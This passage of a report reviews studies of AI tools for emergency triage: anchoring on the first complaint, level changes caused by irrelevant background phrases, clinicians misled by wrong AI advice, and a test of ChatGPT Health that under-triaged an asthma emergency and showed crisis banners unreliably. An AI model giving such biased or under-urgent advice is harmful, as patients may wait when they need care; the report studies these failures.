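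The worst errors occur when a model places a patient recorded at level 1 or 2 at level 4 or 5. Zhu and colleagues found that, for most models with enough of these errors to analyze, confidence was at least as high on the errors as on correct answers. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had lower confidence on these errors. A hospital using either model might send low-confidence cases to a second nurse, but it would first need to check how many of these errors the rule would catch and how much extra work it would create.

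In a further experiment, the models questioned a simulated patient themselves. After ten rounds they had obtained between 58% and 68% of the facts the patient could report, but only 43% to 57% of those about medical history and medication. Triage does not require every fact, but a missed one can matter. If a model never asks a woman with abdominal pain about her last period, its recommendation may still be consistent with the conversation, and a nurse who reads only the summary would then find nothing to correct.

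### When the nurse's level is the answer key

The German study and many others count a model as right when it matches the nurse. This is a weak standard, since nurses are often wrong. Suppose nurses assign the right level to 70 of 100 patients and a model agrees with them on 60. If all 60 agreements are on patients the nurses got right, and the model is also right about the 30 they got wrong, it is right about 90 patients. If the 60 agreements include all 30 of the nurses' errors, it is right about only 30. A 60% agreement rate can therefore come from a model much better or much worse than the nurses.

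Researchers can improve the reference answers by asking several experts to judge each case independently. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, did this with 657 recorded triage interviews in Lille, France. Three senior emergency physicians read the transcripts and vital signs without seeing the triage level the nurse had assigned. Even with time to think, they disagreed at first on 23.6% of cases, so the right level is often debatable. The nurses scored only 0.303 on a scale from 0 to 1 when measured against the physicians' eventual consensus.

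That figure for nurses may be unreliable. The paper gives the same number of patients at every level for the nurses and the experts, which would be unlikely if they disagreed so often. The recordings also came from fewer than ten volunteer nurses and covered less than 1% of visits. The study's own language model scored 0.900, but its accuracy was perfect on the cases used to train it and only about 50% on new ones, so the high score is weak evidence of how it would perform in use.

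The Hong Kong results suggest how much a model's score can depend on the triage levels it is compared with. In a pilot, Wong and Wong compared their system with the levels that clinicians had assigned on duty, and it reached a kappa of about 0.75, against 0.50 for the plain model. In the main study, which used a consensus of senior nurses as the standard, the system reached 0.90 and the plain model 0.80. The pilot used different patients, so the change of standard may not account for the whole increase. But when a model disagrees with a hurried nurse's decision, it may sometimes agree with a more considered one.

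Another approach is to compare urgency ratings with patients' outcomes. In 226 Hong Kong cases with follow-up, the system gave a high-urgency category to 124 of the 130 patients who turned out to be seriously ill, while the nurses on duty had done so for 117. It did this without rating more of the other patients as urgent. This is better evidence than agreement with nurses, but it rests on a difference of seven patients at one hospital, and the broad definition of serious illness covered more than half the sample. The system also had the advantage of a note that a nurse had completed after questioning and examining the patient.

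### Fixing on the first complaint

A completed note leaves out much of the difficulty of triage, because the nurse has already decided what to ask and which answers to record. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on conversations shown a few lines at a time. They used 425 simulated conversations and 50 written by emergency clinicians, and asked for a triage level at five points in each.

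The models did reasonably well when they received the complete record at once, with kappas between 0.59 and 0.70. When they received conversations instead, their agreement was lower at every point and did not improve reliably as evidence arrived. The patient explains the reason for the visit in the first four utterances, and the rest of the conversation made little difference to accuracy.

To find out why, the researchers altered the conversations. Deleting the opening complaint changed the models' accuracy, but deleting the later exchanges hardly affected it. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, accuracy returned to its usual level once the models reached it. The models were therefore relying on the complaint's content, not simply on its position. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on initial information.

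The models detected the later evidence. Two of them could list warning signs from the later exchanges, and they found more in the most urgent cases. Yet for the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level typically fell by a factor of about two to six between the first point and the last. Asking the models to reason at length or follow a written plan did not generally help.

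A simpler method could use the information in such conversations. Zhu and colleagues gave a basic statistical model the facts as they emerged in their own simulated conversations, and its accuracy rose to 59%, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level.

Three clinicians also read 50 of the simulated conversations and chose when to assign a triage level. They tended to wait for more of the conversation than the models did, and their agreement with the reference levels gave kappas between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model reached 0.295 on the same cases. Triage staff usually agree with one another far less closely than these clinicians agreed with the reference levels, so the conversations may have been clearer than real ones, and ambiguity is less likely to explain the models' low scores.

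For the woman with abdominal pain, anchoring could mean that a model assigns level 3 based on her first sentence and keeps it after receiving her late period and fast heart rate as input. Its written rationale might still mention both facts, because a model can mention a fact without giving it enough weight. The nurse would need to check whether the level changed in response to the evidence, not just whether the rationale mentions it.

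The models Srirag and colleagues tested placed most patients at level 2 or 3, so they under-triaged the most critical patients and over-triaged many with minor problems. Nurses will recognize many level 1 patients on sight, whatever the software suggests. The harder cases are those in which a common complaint turns out, halfway through the conversation, to be dangerous. A second language model would be a poor safeguard because it may make the same mistake as the first. The six models agreed with one another more than with the correct level.

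### When one irrelevant fact changes the level

A model can also respond to facts that should have no effect on urgency. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, using records of 352 children's emergency visits. They asked each model for an ESI level, then added one phrase about the child's background and asked again. They kept the symptoms and vital signs the same and instructed the model in the prompt to ignore such background details.

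The researchers began with ten models and excluded one from the bias tests because its answers varied too much from run to run. Seven of the ten gave exactly the same answers in five repeated runs, because the researchers had switched off the random choice of words. The variability that Benning and colleagues observed may therefore be partly due to settings that a hospital could control, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

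Across all the added phrases, the share of levels that changed ranged from 5.3% for the most stable model to about 41% for the least stable. The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. For an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B, some of the results were:

| Added phrase | Moved to a less urgent level | Moved to a more urgent level |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
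| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| No substance use | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Active substance-use disorder | 19.9% | 6.5% |

Even unremarkable phrases such as "English" changed the urgency level for almost a fifth of the children. Part of the effect is therefore a reaction to any added text, so comparing paired phrases is a fairer test of bias. By that test, mentioning homelessness raised the urgency the model assigned, while mentioning substance use mostly lowered it. Lowering the urgency is more dangerous because a stigmatizing label could make a sick patient wait. Race had a smaller effect. The level changed for 19.0% of the children when the phrase described them as Black and 15.9% when it described them as White, a difference of 11 children.

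Other research has found similar effects in adults and in other models. Aljohani and colleagues describe a study by Omar and colleagues, who tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models' recommendations differed by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity without medical justification. Aljohani and colleagues also cite a study by Lee and colleagues, who found that triage models' preferences depended on the combination of a patient's sex and race.

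Larger models and models trained on medical text were not reliably less sensitive to these phrases. The most stable model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained further on triage cases. To check that it had not simply learned to ignore added text, they added that the child was having a seizure, and it moved every case to a more urgent level. But stating that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend still lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.5% for a weekday daytime arrival. A tool that behaves like this in use will under-triage more patients when nurses have the least opportunity to notice.

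Tests of this kind detect only how a model responds to an explicit phrase. The further training used triage levels that nurses had assigned, so the model could still have learned any bias in them. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's levels with patients' outcomes for each group.

A nurse at the desk cannot easily catch either kind of bias, because they see only one patient and one recommendation and cannot know what the model would have suggested if the record had not mentioned homelessness. A level 3 that should have been a level 2 may look entirely reasonable by itself. The hospital has to look for this pattern separately, and altering one phrase at a time in old records is a fairly easy way to start before any patient is at risk.

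### What a live trial would have to measure

No nurse in these studies received a model's suggestion while the patient was waiting. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials in real patient care, and Wong and Wong, like Benning and colleagues, say that prospective studies should come before hospitals rely on such systems. A test on old records can measure how often a model makes a certain error, but not how many of those errors a nurse would catch, how often a wrong suggestion would lead the nurse to change a correct triage level, or whether waiting for an answer would delay the next patient.

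A trial could randomly assign shifts to work with or without the model and compare how quickly critically ill patients receive treatment. It would need to be large because such patients are rare. Suppose nurses under-triage 20% of critical patients and the model might help them reduce this to 15%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 900 critical patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of visits are critical, each group would need around 45,000 visits, and somewhat more if the trial randomizes whole shifts rather than individual patients. A test on 236 records can identify a promising system, but it is far too small to show that the system makes triage safer.

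## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong, with and without explanations

A nurse who reviews a triage tool's suggestions can correct its mistakes but can also overturn suggestions that were right. Review raises accuracy only if it corrects more triage levels than it makes wrong. When the tool is usually right, clinicians must therefore reject wrong suggestions at many times the rate they reject right ones. Researchers have tested whether clinicians can do this by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without explanations.

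### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a tool assigns the right triage level in 900 of 1,000 visits, and nurses override 40% of its wrong levels and 5% of its right ones:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Nurse overrides | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Final level right | 855 | 40 | 895 |

The nurses correct 40 levels and spoil 45, so 895 patients end up at the right level, five fewer than if nobody had reviewed the tool. These nurses are eight times as likely to override a wrong level as a right one. That is still not enough, because right levels are nine times as common. In general, review raises accuracy only when

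share of wrong levels corrected ÷ share of right levels overturned > right levels ÷ wrong levels

The figure on the right rises from 2.3 for a tool that is correct 70% of the time to 49 for one that is correct 98% of the time. A careful nurse might easily exceed 2.3.

The example assumes that whenever a nurse overrides a wrong level, the new level is right. In practice, a nurse might move a patient from level 4 to level 3 when the right level was 2, so review would correct at most 40 errors here. The example also counts all errors equally. A hospital may well prefer the slightly less accurate result if most of the 40 corrections move critically ill patients to a more urgent level and most of the 45 new errors are over-triage.

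Overriding more often does not help a clinician who cannot tell good advice from bad. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, gives a formula for the combined error rate of a clinician and a tool:

combined error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − P)

If a clinician follows the tool equally often whether it is right or wrong, the combined error rate is an average of the tool's error rate and the clinician's own, weighted by how often the clinician follows the tool. The pair therefore cannot do better than the more accurate of the two. For example, if the tool is right 90% of the time, a nurse is right 80% of the time, and the nurse follows the tool in 90% of cases, the combined error rate is 11%, compared with 10% for the tool alone.

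### Clinicians given misleading advice

The best-known experiment on this question, published by Jabbour and colleagues in JAMA in 2023, predates today's language models. The researchers asked hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians had help from an AI model on some of the cases. Some of the models were accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others. The Hospitalist reports that they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations beside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

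Accurate predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points (Patient Safety Learning, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2023). Explanations did not prevent the loss, even though they exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

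Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

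Wrong advice from a language model has a similar effect, even on physicians trained to use one. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

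Physicians who were shown AI errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning across all six, compared with 84.9% for those shown no errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. All the physicians had taken a training course, and the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

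### Nurses and emergency physicians

The experiment closest to triage involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University asked each of them to review 10 past intensive care cases and rate their concern for each patient. Participants saw the vital signs and test results alone, with an AI-generated percentage risk of an emergency, with annotations marking the relevant data, or with both.

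*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The study measured performance by how well participants' concern separated emergencies from other cases, so a fall of more than 100% suggests that they worried more about stable patients than about those in danger. Misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge even cases they handled easily on their own but the algorithm struggled with.

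The annotations made little difference when participants also saw a prediction. Participants followed the predictions even when the accompanying data did not support them. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar that "swept everything else away", Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). TriageGO similarly displays a suggested level with brief reasons beside it. However, most of the participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond.

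Tajima describes an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds for maceration, a softening of the skin caused by moisture. Correct AI recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and incorrect ones significantly reduced accuracy. More experienced staff were less susceptible to incorrect recommendations.

Evidence from emergency physicians is more limited. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for time-critical events, one emergency physician reported changing some decisions after seeing the recommendations, but was not always sure the changes were correct. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations. A surgeon who distrusted the system wanted to know how its developers had trained it, which would require a description of the model rather than an explanation of its output for a particular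 patient.

Surveys suggest that nurses in the same hospital can make both errors, with some correcting the AI too little and others overruling it too much. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* divided 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital into those who tended to trust AI too much (26.8%), those who resisted it (32.2%) and those in between. Alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with an intention to override. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses at nine Shanghai emergency departments that already use an AI triage system. Both surveys measured intentions, which may differ from what nurses do at work. No published experiment seems to have given working triage nurses deliberately wrong AI triage levels to see how many they catch.

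### From diagnosis to triage

Most of the experiments tested diagnosis, so their results apply only partly to triage. In most of these experiments, the clinician and the model had the same written case, whereas a triage nurse can also see and question the patient. The nurse can also use the ESI's fixed questions as a second way to arrive at a level.

Other differences probably make errors harder to catch in triage. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, whereas a triage assessment takes two or three. The researchers had also put errors in half of the cases, so the physicians had more reason to be suspicious than a nurse who has just seen 50 sensible suggestions in a row.

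The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary in size and persistence by task, interface and accountability. It is reasonable to expect that wrong suggestions will lead some triage nurses to choose the wrong level, but not reasonable to assume that the percentage will match those found in radiology or dermatology.

Clinicians may also copy AI less in real consultations than these experiments suggest. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, a statistical classifier could not tell apart the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show what the physicians would have done with a wrong recommendation.

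### What written reasons and citations change

A language model can give reasons in full sentences, which clinicians may find easier to assess than a highlighted image. The most favorable evidence comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

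In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw a diagnosis without the reasoning (25.0% to 30.6%, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct). These figures give little support to the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

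Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning and on 15 with a diagnosis alone. The radiologists were also somewhat more willing to follow correct diagnoses that came with reasoning. When the researchers compared only the cases where the format did not change whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison left out the cases where the format could matter most, so it may understate the benefit.

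Citations can make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that looks up medical sources and cites them in its answers. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

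The table shows how physicians responded when they and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Physician judged that a citation supported CORA | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The researchers did not assign the level of support at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a citation supported it, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The second row also covers only 48 decisions. Even so, when a triage recommendation cites the local guideline, a nurse should check whether the guideline fits the patient before trusting the recommendation.

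Clinicians can also catch errors without using the explanations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a patient chart and a nurse played by a researcher. They chose drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis, then saw recommendations they believed came from an AI. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either said they would stop or asked a senior colleague about 92% of the unsafe ones.

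Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the physicians and showed that these physicians looked at the AI screen more when a recommendation was unsafe. They did not look more at the explanations or go back to the patient's chart. They seem to have recognized the dangerous doses from their own knowledge. This was fairly easy because the researchers had made the errors extreme and set no time limit. A triage level that is wrong by one step would be much harder to recognize.

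The 29% rate at which physicians stopped safe recommendations is also concerning. At these rates, physicians who received 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them unsafe, would stop 83 unsafe ones and 261 safe ones. Stopping a safe dose does no harm if the physician's own choice is equally safe, but changing a correct triage level usually makes it wrong.

### Explanation or tested performance

Supporters of explanations say they can settle disagreements between a clinician and a tool. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that a clinician who can see which factors shaped a surprising recommendation can check whether they make medical sense, whether the clinician or the tool is wrong. It adds that these checks will mostly catch systematic errors, such as bias, because random errors are much harder to identify.

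Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to achieve this for decisions about individual patients. They recommend that hospitals rely instead on rigorous testing of the model's performance. Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, caution against requiring after-the-fact explanations for models too complex to read directly. The complex model still makes the decision, so the explanation can give clinicians a false impression that they understand it. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. *To explain or not to explain* warns that clinicians may also mistake a correlation in the explanation for a cause.

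The experiments so far favor the critics. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them distinguish good advice from bad. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a notable number of errors. Jabbour's result especially weakens the supporters' case because the models in that study were systematically biased, and explanations should be best at exposing that kind of error.

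Explanations have mixed effects on clinicians' trust in AI, and more trust is useful only when the AI's advice is reliable. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies and found that explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two.

Testing cannot fully replace explanations. It can show that a tool is wrong for 10% of patients, or for 20% of those over 80, but not whether it is wrong about the patient at the desk. A nurse still needs some way to judge a single recommendation. One option is a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short points score. It might be less accurate on its own but still lead to better care if nurses can see when it does not apply.

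How easy an explanation is to check may matter more than how much it contains. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. Few physicians can easily check what a highlighted patch on an X-ray implies about a model. A triage nurse can check "heart rate 120" on the monitor, but cannot easily check whether the tool gave it enough weight.

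### Designs that might help

A common proposal is to have clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it does not prevent clinicians from deferring to the AI afterwards. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all recorded an answer first, but when CORA contradicted 48 of their right answers with wrong ones, they abandoned 17.

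Asking clinicians for their own judgment before showing them the AI's also has drawbacks. Spitzer and colleagues cite research showing that diagnostic suggestions help most before physicians have formed a hypothesis and very little afterwards. *AI Consilium* reports that a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found gains from AI as either a first or a second opinion, so the order may matter less than that research implies. Entering a triage level twice would also take time.

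A second approach is to show how likely the advice is to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial in which 72 physicians evaluated six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numeric rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the half who saw only the recommendations. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small.

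The rating was the average from three other language models, which may have detected the planted errors more easily than they would detect ChatGPT's own mistakes. Srirag and colleagues found that different models can make the same mistakes in triage, so a traffic light based on similar models could show green for an error they all make. The trial also combined the general accuracy figure with the case-by-case rating, so it cannot show which of them helped.

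Offering clinicians several options instead of one answer can make them more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, although designers sometimes do this to encourage them to think for themselves. When the first diagnosis on GPT-4's list of five was wrong, the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study chose it 63% to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as they followed a wrong diagnosis presented alone.

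Flagging only disagreements, as Wong and Wong propose for their Hong Kong system, would spare nurses most of the interruptions. No published trial seems to have tested such a flag in triage, but Chanda and colleagues' counts suggest what might happen. In 219 decisions, only one of CORA and the physician was right at first. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 of these (64%), compared with 48 if they had always kept their own answer and 171 if they had always switched to CORA's. A flag can direct attention to the right patients, but the benefit depends on how well the nurse then chooses between the two triage levels. It would also miss any patient for whom the nurse and the tool made the same mistake.

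### Whether the tool would do better alone

The same counts support the view that human review can lower accuracy. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians who had its help were right in 608 (82.6%). They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They rejected wrong answers at about three times the rate of right ones, and would have needed to do so at seven times the rate to match CORA's accuracy.

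Other studies had similar results. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found little benefit from giving physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians in that trial had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

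These comparisons favor the model because the written cases contained everything needed for the right answer. They also measure average accuracy, which can hide the cases where a clinician is most useful. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis. Its treatment choices had better estimated outcomes overall than those of the original clinicians, but that advantage disappeared in some groups of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems.

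The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 US critical care physicians and compared their choices with the ratings of five sepsis experts. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the advice, the figure would have been 31.8%. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different statistically. The trial shows that physicians can resist poor advice, but not that the advice helped them. Those who saw only a list of treatments to avoid did worse, at 42.9%.

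The physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, whether the advice was good or poor. When it was poor, they also tended to pick a neighboring treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and those choices were much more often optimal than treatments further away. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Similarly, a triage nurse who sees a suggestion of level 4 and chooses level 3 may be using the suggestion sensibly without accepting it.

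Suppose the errors in the opening example are concentrated in this way, with 60 of the 100 errors in 200 complex visits. With the same override rates as before, nurses would correct 24 wrong levels in the complex visits and change 7 correct levels to wrong ones, a net gain of 17. In the other 800 visits, they would correct 16 and introduce 38 new errors, a net loss of 22. Overriding only in complex visits would leave 917 patients at the right level, compared with 900 for the tool alone and 895 with overrides in all visits.

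A hospital would have to identify the complex visits in advance, and nurses would still need to act on obvious danger in the other visits. The Conversation's *AI in the Emergency Department* (2026) argues that a doctor's ability to override an AI is not enough to make a safety system, because someone must also decide which tools to use and notice when one starts to fail.

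## ChatGPT Health: triage advice with no clinician involved

When a person at home asks a chatbot whether to go to the emergency department, no nurse checks the answer. The patient alone decides how to act on it, and if the advice is wrong, a hospital may never learn that it contributed to the outcome. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a closely studied product of this kind, on January 7, 2026, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. It is a dedicated part of ChatGPT where users can connect their health data and ask questions about them.

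According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". However, OpenAI also says it worked with physicians on "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", and advice about urgency is triage. US law exempts some decision support for clinicians from regulation as a medical device, but the exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

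OpenAI told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health at first. Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) gives it about 40 million daily users, but that figure probably counts everyone who asked ChatGPT about health.

### A test with 60 written cases

Within days of the launch, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product with 960 prompts for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two vignettes (short case descriptions) for each of 30 medical scenarios in 21 specialties. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians independently used published guidelines to set the right level of urgency for each vignette. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two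 neighboring levels.

The researchers then wrote 16 versions of every vignette by varying the patient's race and sex, whether the vignette included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance. Each prompt asked for a short explanation, one of four triage levels and a confidence rating. It told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first.

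These are the results for the 30 vignettes with a single right answer:

| Right advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

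The over-triage in the first row would not crowd emergency departments directly, because the product sent none of these patients there. It mostly recommended appointments they did not need. The product over-triaged patients who could stay at home in 22 of 64 responses when it had their test results, and in 61 of 64 when it did not. Most people who consult a chatbot have no laboratory results to enter.

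### Four vignettes behind the 52%

The figure that made headlines, 52% of emergencies under-triaged, is 33 of 64 responses. All 64 come from four vignettes about two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The study's supplement gives the count for each:

| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
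|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 under-triaged | 15 of 16 under-triaged |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 under-triaged | 0 of 16 under-triaged |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The prompts behind the 16 responses in each cell differ only in details that rarely changed the answer, so the responses are far from independent tests. A referee made this point in the published peer review file and added that the product seemed to handle emergencies better than the headline figure suggested.

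Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The product recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would lower the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage estimates how often the product fails real patients, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose. But the study shows that the product could repeat one potentially dangerous error almost every time, which an average over many conditions would hide.

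### A friend's reassurance and a missing crisis alert

Remarks from friends or family had a smaller effect than a reader of the study's abstract might expect. Where two triage levels were acceptable, 13.3% of responses shifted from the usual recommendation with such a remark, compared with 3.3% without one. Of the 32 shifted responses, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. In clear urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was no more common with the remark than without it.

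Race and sex had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one. The data are compatible with an under-triage rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for White patients.

The results on suicide risk are more worrying. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The researchers tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without test results, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes. For one patient who had thought about a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, even though such results do not make the patient safer.

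Mount Sinai's press release goes further and calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts in the supplement support this only weakly. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses about patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, 23 of 96 about those with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 about those with passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. It therefore appeared least often for the group at lowest risk, and all 23 banners in the middle group came from a single scenario. It is fair to call the alerts unreliable, which is already a serious problem.

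Other chatbots have similar gaps. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, a September 2026 benchmark, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of the 30 cases that needed one, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

### The asthma patient told to wait

The patient in the asthma vignette is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours, and has had only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. The version with test results includes a heart rate of 102, a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute, and blood oxygen of 93% to 94%. Peak flow, the fastest rate at which the patient can blow air out, is 320 liters a minute, compared with a personal best of 520.

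The most important finding is the patient's blood carbon dioxide level, which is slightly high at 46 mmHg. Fast breathing normally clears carbon dioxide, so the level should be low. A raised level suggests the patient is tiring and no longer moving enough air. The researchers treat this combination as a sign of impending respiratory failure, for which the right advice is to go to the emergency department now.

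One of ChatGPT Health's explanations described the carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

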